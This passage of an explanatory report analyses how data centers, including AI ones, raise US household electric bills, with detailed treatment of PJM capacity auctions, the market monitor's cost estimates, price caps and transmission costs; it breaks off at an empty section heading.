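# How AI data centers affect household electric bills in the United States

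## What the October 2026 report said and what makes up an electric bill

At the end of October 2026, the technology site Tom's Guide reported in *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* that data centers are raising electric bills for millions of Americans, including people who have no data center in their town. Data centers are the buildings that house the computers behind AI, cloud storage, streaming and most other online services. New ones can be very large. A data center of 100 to 1,000 megawatts could use as much electricity in a year as roughly 80,000 to 800,000 homes, according to USAFacts in *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026). Tom's Guide explains that utilities may have to build power plants, substations and high-voltage lines for customers of that size, and that local rules can spread part of the cost across everyone in the region who pays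 for electricity.

Amanda Caswell, who wrote the article, collected other people's estimates and made none of her own. PJM Interconnection operates the grid and the wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and its independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of four auctions to data centers. Caswell also cites an estimate of $168 to $216 a year for Maryland households, PJM's own earlier estimate of the effect on bills, a forecast of household rates by the consulting firm ICF, a university model of wholesale prices in 2030, surveys by Consumer Reports and Gallup, and the steps that several states and technology companies have taken to keep the cost away from households. Adding these figures together makes no sense, because the auction total measures payments to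 power plants rather than household bills, and the surveys record what people have noticed without establishing the cause.

Nobody has a national figure for data centers' effect on household electric bills. Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told NPR for *AI data centers* (2026) that "a single, clean number" for the whole country is not possible because non-disclosure agreements hide much of what particular data centers pay. Caswell repeats this view. Lucy Qiu of the University of Maryland told NPR that how much households pay, and when, depends on a utility's power contracts, its retail rates and its regulators' decisions.

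### The parts of a bill

A rate is the price a customer pays for one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A monthly bill is the rate times the amount used, plus any fixed charges. Households with very different rates can have similar bills if they use different amounts of electricity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that in the summer of 2026, the average household in the Pacific states will use 660 kilowatt-hours a month at 26.25 cents each, for a bill of $173. It forecasts that the average household in the Mountain states will pay only 15.27 cents per kilowatt-hour but use 1,153 kilowatt-hours a month, for a bill of $176. A hot summer can also raise a household's bill without any change in its rate.

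For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, a rate increase of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour adds $9 to the monthly bill. Wholesale markets quote prices per megawatt-hour, which is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so a wholesale increase of $10 per megawatt-hour adds the same $9 if all of it reaches the household. The average residential rate in 2025 was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. At that rate, this household's bill is about $156 a month. PJM estimates in the Tom's Guide article that rising capacity costs could add 1.5% to 5% to some bills, which would be roughly $2 to $8 a month for this household.

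Several costs make up the rate. Energy is the electricity itself, which costs more when fuel prices rise. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available at peak demand, the highest load of the year, even if they rarely run. (Load means the demand for electricity at a given moment, or a customer that creates it.) Transmission covers the high-voltage lines between regions, and distribution covers the local poles and wires that reach homes. The rest is taxes, fees and public programs.

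The proportions vary a lot by utility. The news site Heatmap and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run a database of residential rates, which the think tank Third Way used for *Electricity Prices in New Jersey* and companion sheets on Maine, Massachusetts and New York. In the table, generation includes both energy and capacity.

| Utility | Generation | Transmission | Distribution | Other |
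|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSE&G, New Jersey | 49% | 24% | 22% | 5% |
| Central Maine Power | 43% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Eversource, Massachusetts | 48% | 14% | 16% | 22% |
| National Grid, New York | 43% | 8% | 13% | 36% |

All four utilities are in the Northeast, where rates are high, so these figures are examples and not national averages. Heatmap's *Data Collection and Estimation Methodology* explains that the analysts sort each charge on a utility's standard household plan by purpose and put whatever fits none of the main purposes in the last column, "other". That can include discounts for poor households, energy-efficiency programs, environmental costs and pensions.

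Separating capacity from energy requires wholesale market data. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, put the total cost of wholesale power in the region at $82.67 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Energy made up 59.6% of that, transmission 22.4% and capacity 15.8%, and the rest was small charges for grid services and administration. Capacity's share was 6.5% in 2024. New auction prices took effect in June 2025, and capacity rose from an average of 5.4% of the monthly cost from January to May to 22.4% from June to December.

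In PJM in 2025, capacity made up about a fifth of the combined cost of energy and capacity, and closer to three tenths after June. If the generation part of a PSE&G bill in New Jersey split the same way, capacity would make up roughly 10% to 14% of the household's total bill. This estimate applies a regional average to a single utility, so it gives only an order of magnitude. But it explains how a capacity price can rise several-fold while bills rise by a much smaller percentage.

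### Who sets the rate

Investor-owned utilities are private companies with a local monopoly, and in exchange a state public utility commission controls what they charge. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives generally answer to local governments or their members instead.

A commission sets rates in a legal proceeding called a rate case. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, describe the steps in a Columbia University review that had funding from Google.org. The commission first determines the utility's rate base, which is the value of its plants, lines and other equipment after depreciation. It multiplies the rate base by an allowed rate of return and adds operating expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes:

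allowed revenue = (rate base × allowed return) + operating expenses

The commission then divides that revenue among customer groups, a step called cost allocation, and decides how much each group will pay through fixed monthly charges and how much through the price per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year and adds $1 billion of new lines to its rate base, with an allowed return of 7%. It may now collect another $70 million a year, before depreciation and upkeep. If the commission spreads this evenly over all sales, it comes to 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $3 a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Disputes about data centers are very often about whether such costs should be spread evenly. The costs of lines and plants are fixed, meaning they do not change with the amount of electricity sold. A large new customer who pays toward them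 can therefore leave less for everyone else to cover, and load growth can lower rates in some circumstances.

What goes into the rate base depends on the state. Nearly all of the country originally had vertically integrated utilities, monopolies that owned both the power plants and the wires. Congress began to open generation to competition in 1978 and went further in 1992, and the industry in many regions then separated generation from the wires business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). In states that restructured this way, utilities buy power on a wholesale market instead of owning most of the plants that generate it. Much of the Southeast and the West has no regional operator running such a market. There, a power plant built to serve data centers typically enters the utility's rate base, and its cost reaches households through a rate case.

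In a restructured state, generators submit bids, and the market operator calls on the cheapest plants first, then on more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Every plant that runs receives the price bid by the last plant needed. A large new load can bring a more expensive plant into use and raise the price for all buyers, so a data center may increase other customers' bills even if it pays for every kilowatt-hour it uses.

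Authority over these costs is also divided. In Ohio, for instance, the state commission approves distribution rates and the line items called riders. According to *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), a PJM briefing, generation costs come from PJM's wholesale markets, and transmission costs come from PJM's regional plans and the utilities' own projects, under formulas that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. A state commission that wants to shield households from data-center costs therefore directly controls only part of the bill.

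Changes in wholesale costs also take time to reach household bills. Most households pay a rate based on the average cost over a season, not the price in each hour. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the generation part of the rate typically lags changes in the wholesale price of fuels such as natural gas, and the length of the lag depends on contracts. Capacity costs are also delayed because the auctions take place well before the payments. PJM's July 2026 auction, for example, secured power plants for the year that begins in mid-2028. ComEd, the largest electric utility in Illinois, told customers in 2026 that a 2025 auction would add $2 to $3 a month to the average household bill, according to *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (Energy Connects, 2026).

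Increases in wholesale costs reach household bills only in part, at least as a percentage. PJM's total wholesale cost rose 49%, from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025. Passed on at once and in full, that would add 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $24 a month for the household in the example. In Pennsylvania, which is in PJM, the default price that households pay for supply rose 15% in 2026, largely because of wholesale energy costs, the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office found in its *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026). Supply is only part of the bill, and the cost of local wires doesn't depend on the wholesale market. Some of the remaining increase may reach households later, as older supply contracts run out.

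### Rates since 2019

The usual reference for retail electricity prices is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July 2026 with data through 2025. Utility Dive (2026), using the laboratory's figures, reported that residential rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025. Consumer prices rose about 26% over the same years, so the increase in residential rates after inflation was about 5.6%. The Congressional Research Service gives lower figures for residential prices, 29% before inflation and 3% after, but those are the laboratory's averages for all customers, including businesses.

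Most of the real increase came in 2025, when rates across all customers rose 2.6% after inflation. They had risen very little after inflation in the previous five years. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also find that prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that residential prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025. The timing fits the growth of data centers, PJM's higher capacity prices, and a rise in the price of natural gas, so we can't tell from timing alone whether data centers caused the increase.

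The national average doesn't show how much rate changes differed between states. After inflation, rates rose from 2019 to 2025 by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut and Rhode Island. A 2-cent increase adds $18 a month to the bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. Real rates fell in more than twenty states. Increases this large also happened before the AI boom. USAFacts calculates that since 2000, a state's residential rates have had roughly a 1 in 20 chance of rising by more than 20% after inflation within three years.

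In the Consumer Reports survey cited in the Tom's Guide article, 81% of respondents who had lived in the same home for at least three years said their electric bills had gone up. Ordinary inflation would produce that answer in most places, even without data centers. As a share of income, bills have stayed near their lowest level on record since 2019, although that share has grown since 2023, particularly for the poorest fifth of customers. One in three households earning less than $50,000 a year spends at least 5% of its income on electricity, so an extra $5 or $10 a month matters to them.

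Much of the increase comes from causes other than data centers, the largest of which is spending on wires. Utilities' annual investment in distribution grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, mostly to replace or strengthen existing equipment. 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Regulators granted 64% of the money requested between 2021 and 2025, so more increases are probably coming regardless of what happens with AI.

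Storms and wildfires have added to electric bills in some states. Rivera Rivota and colleagues estimate wildfire costs in California at about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average household customer of Central Maine Power pays about $20 a month for recovery from the winter storms of 2024, and in Florida that year's hurricanes added between 1.2 and 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential rates. Because of rooftop solar panels, utilities in California, New York and New England now sell less electricity than they otherwise would and must recover their fixed costs from fewer kilowatt-hours.

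Fuel prices also affect electric bills. Natural gas was expensive in 2022 and pushed up wholesale prices again in 2025. Monitoring Analytics attributes 58.5% of the 2025 rise in PJM's energy price to fuel and related supplies. Data centers may account for part of that share, because when demand grows and a less efficient plant has to run, the extra gas it burns also counts as a fuel cost.

### Data centers' share of electricity use

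American electricity demand grew by only about 0.5% a year on average between 2005 and 2025, but it grew by 2.6% in 2024. Data centers account for a large part of the faster growth, though no government agency comprehensively tracks how much electricity they use. The best figures come from a model in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The model uses industry data on server and chip shipments to estimate how many machines are in operation and how much power each draws on average over a year, then adds the power used for storage, networking and cooling and the power lost within the building.

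They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of U.S. electricity. This replaces the 4.4% figure for 2023 that the Tom's Guide article took from the same laboratory's previous report. In their model, consumption grows by 22% in 2025 and another 29% in 2026, reaching about 300 terawatt-hours, or around 7% of the national total. Their central estimate for 2030 is 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

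Much of the uncertainty comes from how heavily AI servers are used. Servers that answer users' requests need enough capacity for the busiest moments and may do little the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 these servers will run at 20% of their computing capacity on average and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases total data-center consumption in 2030 by more than a fifth. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, bases its estimate on construction projects instead of chip shipments and gets a similar but wider range of 9% to 17%.

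National percentages are a poor guide to local strain, because about 41% of data-center capacity is in Texas and Virginia. They also cover much more than AI. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of data-center electricity today, and *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026), from the power supplier ENGIE Resources, repeats that figure. EPRI also estimates that data centers use 4% to 5% of the country's electricity, which would put AI's share at around 1%. The phrase "AI data centers" is therefore too narrow for most of the numbers in the Tom's Guide article, which include ordinary cloud computing and streaming. It describes the growth much better, because AI servers account for 55% of data-center electricity by 2030 in the central case of Smith and colleagues, before counting the power needed to cool them. That is about 357 terawatt-hours, nearly twice what all American data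 centers used in 2024.

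## How PJM's capacity auctions spread the cost to 67 million people

The largest dollar figure in the Tom's Guide article, the $29.4 billion that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers, comes from PJM's capacity auctions. Each auction covers one year, from June to the following May. PJM bills the utilities and retailers that supply homes and businesses in its region, and they pass the cost on to their customers. Prices are in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. The price was $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024. For the next four years it is $269.92, $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

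The latest auction, in July 2026, set the same price for every area, so a household in Delaware faces the same capacity price as one in Northern Virginia, which has far more data centers. David Lapp, who heads Maryland's official advocate for utility customers, said after the December 2025 auction that "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland" (Phillips, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*). The Tom's Guide article is right that a capacity price can raise the bill of someone who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest data center.

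### How the auction works

PJM first forecasts peak demand for the year the auction covers. According to *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, the forecast now depends most on the large new customers that utilities report to PJM, mostly data centers, and less on local industry, the spread of electric vehicles and similar trends. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years ahead, but it is behind schedule and held the July 2026 auction only about 23 months before the year it covers.

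PJM then adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It aims to limit shortages to an average of at most one day in ten years, which for 2028/29 takes 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak. Since no plant is always available, PJM credits each one with only part of its full capacity. The requirement for 2028/29 is 156,013 of these credited megawatts.

PJM then sets a demand curve, which is the most it will pay for each possible quantity of capacity. It pays more per megawatt when supply is short of the requirement and less when there is plenty. Power plant owners and businesses that agree to cut their electricity use on request offer capacity at a price they would accept. A few large owners could push up the price by asking for more money than their plants need, so PJM limits the offers of existing plants when the market fails a test of competition, as it did in July 2026.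 PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point is the clearing price, which every accepted plant receives, even if its owner offered the capacity for much less.

A simplified example shows how much a small increase in the forecast can cost. Suppose a region needs 97,000 megawatts and has exactly that much available for $30 per megawatt-day or less. Its customers pay about $1.1 billion a year. If utilities then forecast 3,000 megawatts of new data centers, and the owners of the only plants left ask for up to $270, the clearing price rises to $270 for all 100,000 megawatts and the total becomes $9.9 billion. The data centers make up 3% of demand, so they pay 3% of the total, about $0.3 billion, and everyone else pays $8.5 billion a year more than before.

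This can happen even if none of those data centers is built, because PJM buys capacity for the load it forecasts. If a developer later cancels a project, the auction price for that year doesn't change.

Most of the extra money goes to plants that were already running. New plants and upgrades accounted for 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in July 2026, or 0.4%. The usual argument for paying every plant the same high price is that it keeps older plants open and persuades developers to build new ones, which should then bring the price down. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), who investigated the auctions for New Jersey's utility board, conclude in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* that this is not working at present. They say that permits, sites and equipment are too hard to get for developers to build new plants quickly. They also think that a one-year price guarantee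 is too weak an incentive when investors don't know how many data centers will arrive or what rules later auctions will have.

### The price cap and the shortage

The last three prices, all above $300, would have been higher without a cap. After the price jumped to $269.92, PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, to set a maximum of about $325 and a minimum of about $175. This price collar was due to expire after two auctions, but it also applied to the July 2026 auction. Each of the three prices was the maximum for its year, which varies slightly with how PJM credits plants.

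PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the collar, using the offers it had received. The simulated price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in ComEd's Chicago-area territory. Total charges would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The market monitor estimates that the collar saved $3.2 billion and $9.9 billion in the two earlier auctions, according to two Utility Dive reports.

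In the simulation, the extra $13.3 billion bought only 77 more megawatts, because nearly all the capacity on offer had already cleared at the cap. This makes the cap look like a good deal for customers, at least for a year so close that most developers had no time to build anything. PJM warns that it doesn't know what plant owners would have offered without a cap. It also says that a cap can discourage investment, in which case customers would pay more later because supply would be tighter.

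PJM could not buy enough capacity at the capped price. It has 149,182 megawatts for 2028/29, which is 6,831 less than it requires. That total includes plants that some utilities commit for their own customers outside the auction. The reserve will be 14.7% of peak demand instead of 20%. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 megawatts, which PJM blamed on a surge in data-center load combined with supply-chain problems. Such a shortage leaves less margin for error in running the grid, though PJM stresses that it does not necessarily mean blackouts.

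The shortage may also delay relief for households. While the price is at the cap, adding data centers to the forecast cannot raise it, and removing a few would not lower it. In January 2026 PJM reduced its forecast for the next several years. Analysts at the bank Jefferies said prices would still reach the cap even with another 10,000 megawatts of supply, Utility Dive reported.

### The market monitor's estimate

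Monitoring Analytics estimates the data centers' effect on each auction by taking existing and forecast data-center load out of the demand forecast, leaving the rest of the auction unchanged, and recalculating the charges. For the July 2026 auction, the difference between the real and recalculated charges is $6.3 billion, or 38.2% of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). For the last four auctions, it is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46.2%.

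| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Attributed to data centers | Share | Data-center load in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 17,071 MW |
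| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 21,470 MW |

The data centers' share fell even though their load in the forecast nearly tripled, probably because of the price cap. Since 2026/27, additional data centers could no longer raise the price, so they have mostly added to the shortage. The charges that remain in the counterfactual have also grown, from about $5.4 billion in the first of these auctions to about $10.1 billion in the last. If Monitoring Analytics kept the price floor when it recalculated, those charges could not fall very far, since the capacity PJM bought in July 2026 would still cost $8.8 billion at the $175 floor.

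Much of the effect comes from data centers that were not yet operating when PJM held the auction. For 2027/28, Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion to data centers that developers had not yet built.

The four auctions cover June 2025 through May 2029, so customers have not yet paid most of the $29.4 billion. If the charges build up evenly over each year, about $13 billion of it had come due by the end of November 2026, after all of 2025/26 and half of 2026/27. Some press accounts treat the full sum as already spent. The monitor did something similar in a June 2026 memo, Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), when it stated that data centers had imposed $23 billion on existing customers "to date". That was the total for three auctions covering the period through May 2028, and only about $10 billion of it had come due by the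 end of June 2026.

Spread over 67 million people and four years, $29.4 billion comes to about $110 per person per year. This average covers all electricity use in the region, including offices, factories and the data centers themselves, so it doesn't measure the increase in household bills.

### What a household pays

Capacity charges depend on how much electricity a customer uses at peak demand. For a household that draws 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) on the hottest afternoon of the year, the calculation is:

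annual capacity cost = 0.003 × price per megawatt-day × 365

This gives about $32 a year at a capacity price of $28.92 per megawatt-day and about $356 a year at $325, an increase of $27 a month. Adjustments for reserves and the way PJM credits plants would change the result by several percent, and contracts and utility-owned plants can change it much more.

New Jersey's bill increases in 2025 were close to this calculation. When the price rose to $269.92 that June, the example household's cost went up by about $22 a month. The same month, New Jersey's utility board said capacity prices were the main cause of bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02, according to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* in the newsletter theenergynewsbeat. The figures are close partly because New Jersey is a restructured state that relies on PJM's markets for its capacity. Lahvis and colleagues describe its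 customers as directly and fully exposed to the results.

The next increase, from $269.92 to $329.17, was much smaller and adds about $5 a month for the same household. Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026/27 to rise by $2.50 for Pepco customers and fall by $3.36, after credits, for BGE customers around Baltimore. PJM's estimate in the Tom's Guide article, that capacity costs could add 1.5% to 5% to some bills, is about right for an increase of this size but would be far too low for the one in June 2025.

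Many customers are partly protected from the auction price. PJM notes that the $16.4 billion in charges for 2028/29 is the capacity sold multiplied by the price, and that customers as a whole will pay less. A utility that owns power plants pays the auction price for its customers' capacity but also receives that price for its plants' capacity, so the payments largely cancel out. A long-term fixed-price contract protects a supplier in a similar way. Households in PJM's vertically integrated states are therefore less exposed than those in New Jersey or Maryland.

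A regional average avoids some of these problems. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finds that higher capacity prices added 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour to wholesale costs in PJM in 2025, and it expects them to add another 0.6 cents in 2026. The market monitor's data give almost the same result for 2025. They show capacity rising from about $3.60 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to about $13.10, an increase of about 0.95 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the two-year increase of 1.5 cents comes to $13.50 a month, half of the $27 in the example above. One reason for the difference is that homes with air conditioning use a larger share of their electricity at peak demand than the many factories and data centers that run at a steady level all year, so capacity costs households more per kilowatt-hour than it costs the average customer.

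Both of those figures cover the whole increase in capacity costs, whatever caused it. Monitoring Analytics calculated in August 2026 that data centers' effect on capacity charges accounted for $10.48 of the $116.53 cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power between January and July. That is 9%, or about $9 a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours if all of it reached the bill. The figure excludes any effect that data centers had on energy prices or transmission charges (Utility Dive, 2026).

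Wholesale power became more expensive in 2026 mainly because of energy costs, not capacity costs. Energy cost $24 more per megawatt-hour than in the same months of 2025, while capacity cost about $11 more. Part of the increase in energy costs came from an exceptionally expensive January, when a winter storm hit the region.

### How far data centers explain the increase

Monitoring Analytics says data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. It estimates that without any data centers, capacity charges would still be $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion a year, compared with $2.2 billion in 2024/25.

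Another cause is a change in how PJM credits power plants, which took effect with the 2025/26 auction. The full capacity of the plants and demand-cutting programs on offer grew by about 17,300 megawatts from the previous auction, mainly because the area of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, had rejoined with both its plants and its customers. But the capacity PJM credited them with fell by about 13,300 megawatts. The market tightened by far less than that, because PJM measures its requirement in the same credits. Still, the method clearly matters. In July 2026, natural gas plants offered 5,550 more credited megawatts than in the previous auction, and PJM names a more generous credit as one of the main reasons.

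The monitor published at least seven sets of recalculations of the 2025/26 auction, but they can't be used to divide the increase among data centers, crediting and other rules. Each recalculation changes part of the auction and keeps the rest fixed, and the separate effects don't add up to the total. The sixth set, Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), covers the price collar, and the seventh covers data centers.

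In the simplified example, removing the 3,000 megawatts of data centers brings the price back from $270 to $30. Adding 3,000 megawatts of cheap supply, perhaps by crediting existing plants with more capacity, does the same. Either change alone would save the same $8.8 billion, so adding the two savings together would give twice the actual increase. Monitoring Analytics can therefore be correct that charges for 2025/26 would have been $9.3 billion lower without data centers, even if a different rule would also have prevented much of the same increase.

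Data centers are the main cause on the demand side. The monitor found that data centers caused almost all of the growth in actual and forecast load behind the 2025/26 and 2026/27 auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities. Lahvis and colleagues also call data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortages.

The increase also looks larger when measured from 2024/25, when capacity was unusually cheap. The price for 2018/19 was $164.77, and total charges that year were $10.9 billion. The charges for 2028/29 are more than seven times those for 2024/25 but only 50% higher than those for 2018/19, before adjusting for inflation. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, a plant credited with 1,000 megawatts earned about $10.6 million a year from the auction, which may have been too little to keep some older plants open. If so, the price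 would have had to rise at some point even without data centers. However, Lahvis and colleagues note that PJM secured enough capacity at lower prices in the past, although demand was hardly growing then.

The monitor's estimate is the change in all customers' capacity charges combined, including those that data centers pay. For 2028/29, data centers make up about 13% of forecast peak demand. If all of them are built and they pay in proportion to their load, they will pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers will pay the remaining $14.3 billion, about $4.2 billion more than the $10.1 billion in the counterfactual. On the same reasoning, about $105 of the $356 charged to the household with 3 kilowatts at peak in 2028/29 would be due to data centers, or $9 a month. For 2025/26, before the cap, it would be about $180 of $296, or $15 a month. These amounts don't account for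 any protection from contracts or utility-owned plants.

There are good reasons to think the forecasts included some data centers that will never open and so will pay nothing. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. RTO Insider, a trade publication, cites a former Google executive's view that requests could be five to ten times the number of data centers that companies build. It also reports that PJM reduced the utilities' numbers only slightly in its 2025 forecast. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) objected that utilities had asked PJM to plan for 32,000 megawatts of new data centers by 2028, about as much as in some forecasts for the entire country. At roughly $30 billion per 1,000 megawatts, those data centers would cost close to $1 trillion to build.

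PJM used a lower number in the July 2026 auction, but its forecast still included 16,436 megawatts of data centers beyond those already in its underlying load figures. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS said in a report covered by Utility Dive that local opposition has since grown and developers have canceled some major projects.

The monitor's estimate may also understate data centers' total effect. It leaves out energy and transmission costs, and it doesn't show how much the same load would have raised capacity prices without the cap. It is a good estimate of how much lower capacity charges would be if PJM took data centers out of the forecast and changed nothing else, but it is a poor measure of what data centers have added to household bills so far.

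### A separate auction for data centers

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take new data centers out of the regular auction. Under its June 2026 proposal, data centers already operating on June 1, 2026 would stay in, and PJM would drop all forecast data-center load from the next two auctions. Each new data center of 5 megawatts or more would need a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid. The plant's output would have to roughly match the data center's use hour by hour, so a solar farm would qualify only with batteries.

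A data center without such a contract could get one in a separate auction open only to new plants. If it still had no contract, PJM could cut off its power when supplies were short. PJM would no longer have to forecast this demand, because data centers would bid for specific amounts. If a data center failed to open, the two parties to its contract would bear the loss.

Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that this is the only way for technology companies in PJM to keep their White House pledge to protect other customers from higher prices. His logic is sound for new data centers. In the simplified example, the data centers that need the 3,000 megawatts would pay $270 or more for their own supply, and everyone else would go back to paying $30. But the proposal would not return PJM to 2024/25 prices, because existing data centers would still be in the regular auction,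 and plant closures and the newer crediting rules would still affect it. The proposal might also slow data-center construction, since a new gas plant can take years to build.

Phillips notes that Bowring supports the proposal and so has a stake in how people interpret the $29.4 billion figure. Readers can still inspect the method, whose main limits are described above.

### PJM's backstop procurement

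PJM has chosen a more limited plan, a one-time purchase of extra capacity under contracts of up to 15 years to cover the shortage left by the July 2026 auction. The idea came from a January 2026 agreement in which the Trump administration and the 13 governors in PJM's region called for such an auction by September, paid for by data centers, according to mestes in *Anatomy of a Delay*. PJM first proposed, in April, to buy about 14,900 megawatts. It later reduced the target to whatever the July auction failed to buy, Utility Dive reported.

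In July PJM's board decided to reduce the target further for any new supply that others had already arranged. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) lists what counts: signed contracts with new plants, new plants in approved utility plans, and commitments by large customers to use less power when asked.

PJM proposed to divide the plan's cost among areas of the grid, and then among the suppliers in each area in proportion to their load. Households would have paid along with data centers unless state regulators intervened. On September 29 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, saying the division of costs might be unjust and unreasonable. The Department of Energy had told the commission that large customers, not households, must fund the power their projects need. On September 30 PJM postponed the procurement,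 which had been due to start that morning, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", as Howland reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).

PJM filed a new version on October 29 that would divide the cost based on how much each area's large loads will grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Suppliers would submit offers from March 1 to 28, 2027, and PJM would publish the results on May 10. The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day, close to the price PJM simulated for the July auction without a cap.

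The new formula should direct more of the cost to areas where data centers are expanding, but it doesn't guarantee that the data centers there will pay it. PJM bills utilities and retailers, and under the original plan states would decide how to divide the cost among retail customers, Power Magazine reported. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the first version could cost households up to $10.63 a month in Potomac Edison's area but only 39 cents in BGE's. Both figures assume the maximum price and that residential customers pay the whole amount.

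The procurement would also leave data centers in the regular auctions, where their forecast load would continue to affect the price everyone pays. This is the monitor's main objection. If PJM bought the full 6,831 megawatts at the maximum price, the contracts would cost about $1.4 billion a year before subtracting what the new plants earn in the regular auctions. That is much less than the $6.3 billion the monitor attributes to data centers in the July auction alone.

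The amount PJM needs to buy may now be far smaller. According to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026), utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at Jefferies say the target could be as low as 630 megawatts. At the maximum price, that would cost about $130 million a year. The lower forecasts came more than three months after the July auction, and the price for 2028/29 is still $325.

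## Power lines for Northern Virginia and the neighboring states that help pay

PJM also spreads the cost of large power lines across its region, though less evenly than the cost of capacity. Households near a cluster of data centers can pay more for those lines than households farther away, even if the cluster is in another state.

The world's largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia, where Loudoun County alone has about 250, NPR reports. Data centers in Dominion's service area drew 3,600 megawatts at the end of 2024, and their annual consumption had grown more than sevenfold since 2013, according to a complaint by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's advocate for household customers. Dominion expects peak demand to rise from 24,271 megawatts in 2025 to 31,939 in 2030. Its latest long-term plan lists 88 transmission projects, costing $2.4 billion, that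 it needs mainly to connect data centers.

### The new regional lines

PJM plans larger lines at the regional level. It looks several years ahead for parts of the grid that would become overloaded, invites developers to propose solutions, and submits its choices to its board. Projects from three recent rounds total more than $22 billion. The Maryland office says data centers are overwhelmingly the reason for them, and in its analysis of the latest round, PJM identifies data centers forecast for Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia as major reasons.

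| Round (date of PJM's recommendation) | Cost across PJM | Maryland's share of that cost | Charges to Maryland customers over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (December 2023) | $5.1 billion | $628 million | $561 million |
| 2024 (February 2025) | $5.3 billion | $533 million | $550 million |
| 2025 (February 2026) | $11.8 billion | $839 million | $510 million |
| Total | $22.3 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

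The last two columns are the Maryland office's estimates of the same expense, so they shouldn't be added together. The $2.0 billion is Maryland's share of the cost of building the lines, and the $1.6 billion is what customers would pay toward them in the first ten years, including investors' returns.

One of the largest projects is Valley Link, a group of lines that run mainly through Virginia and West Virginia and end near Frederick, Maryland. Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) is also building lines in Maryland, at an estimated cost of $634 million. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel links these lines to data centers planned for Northern Virginia.

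### How PJM divides the cost

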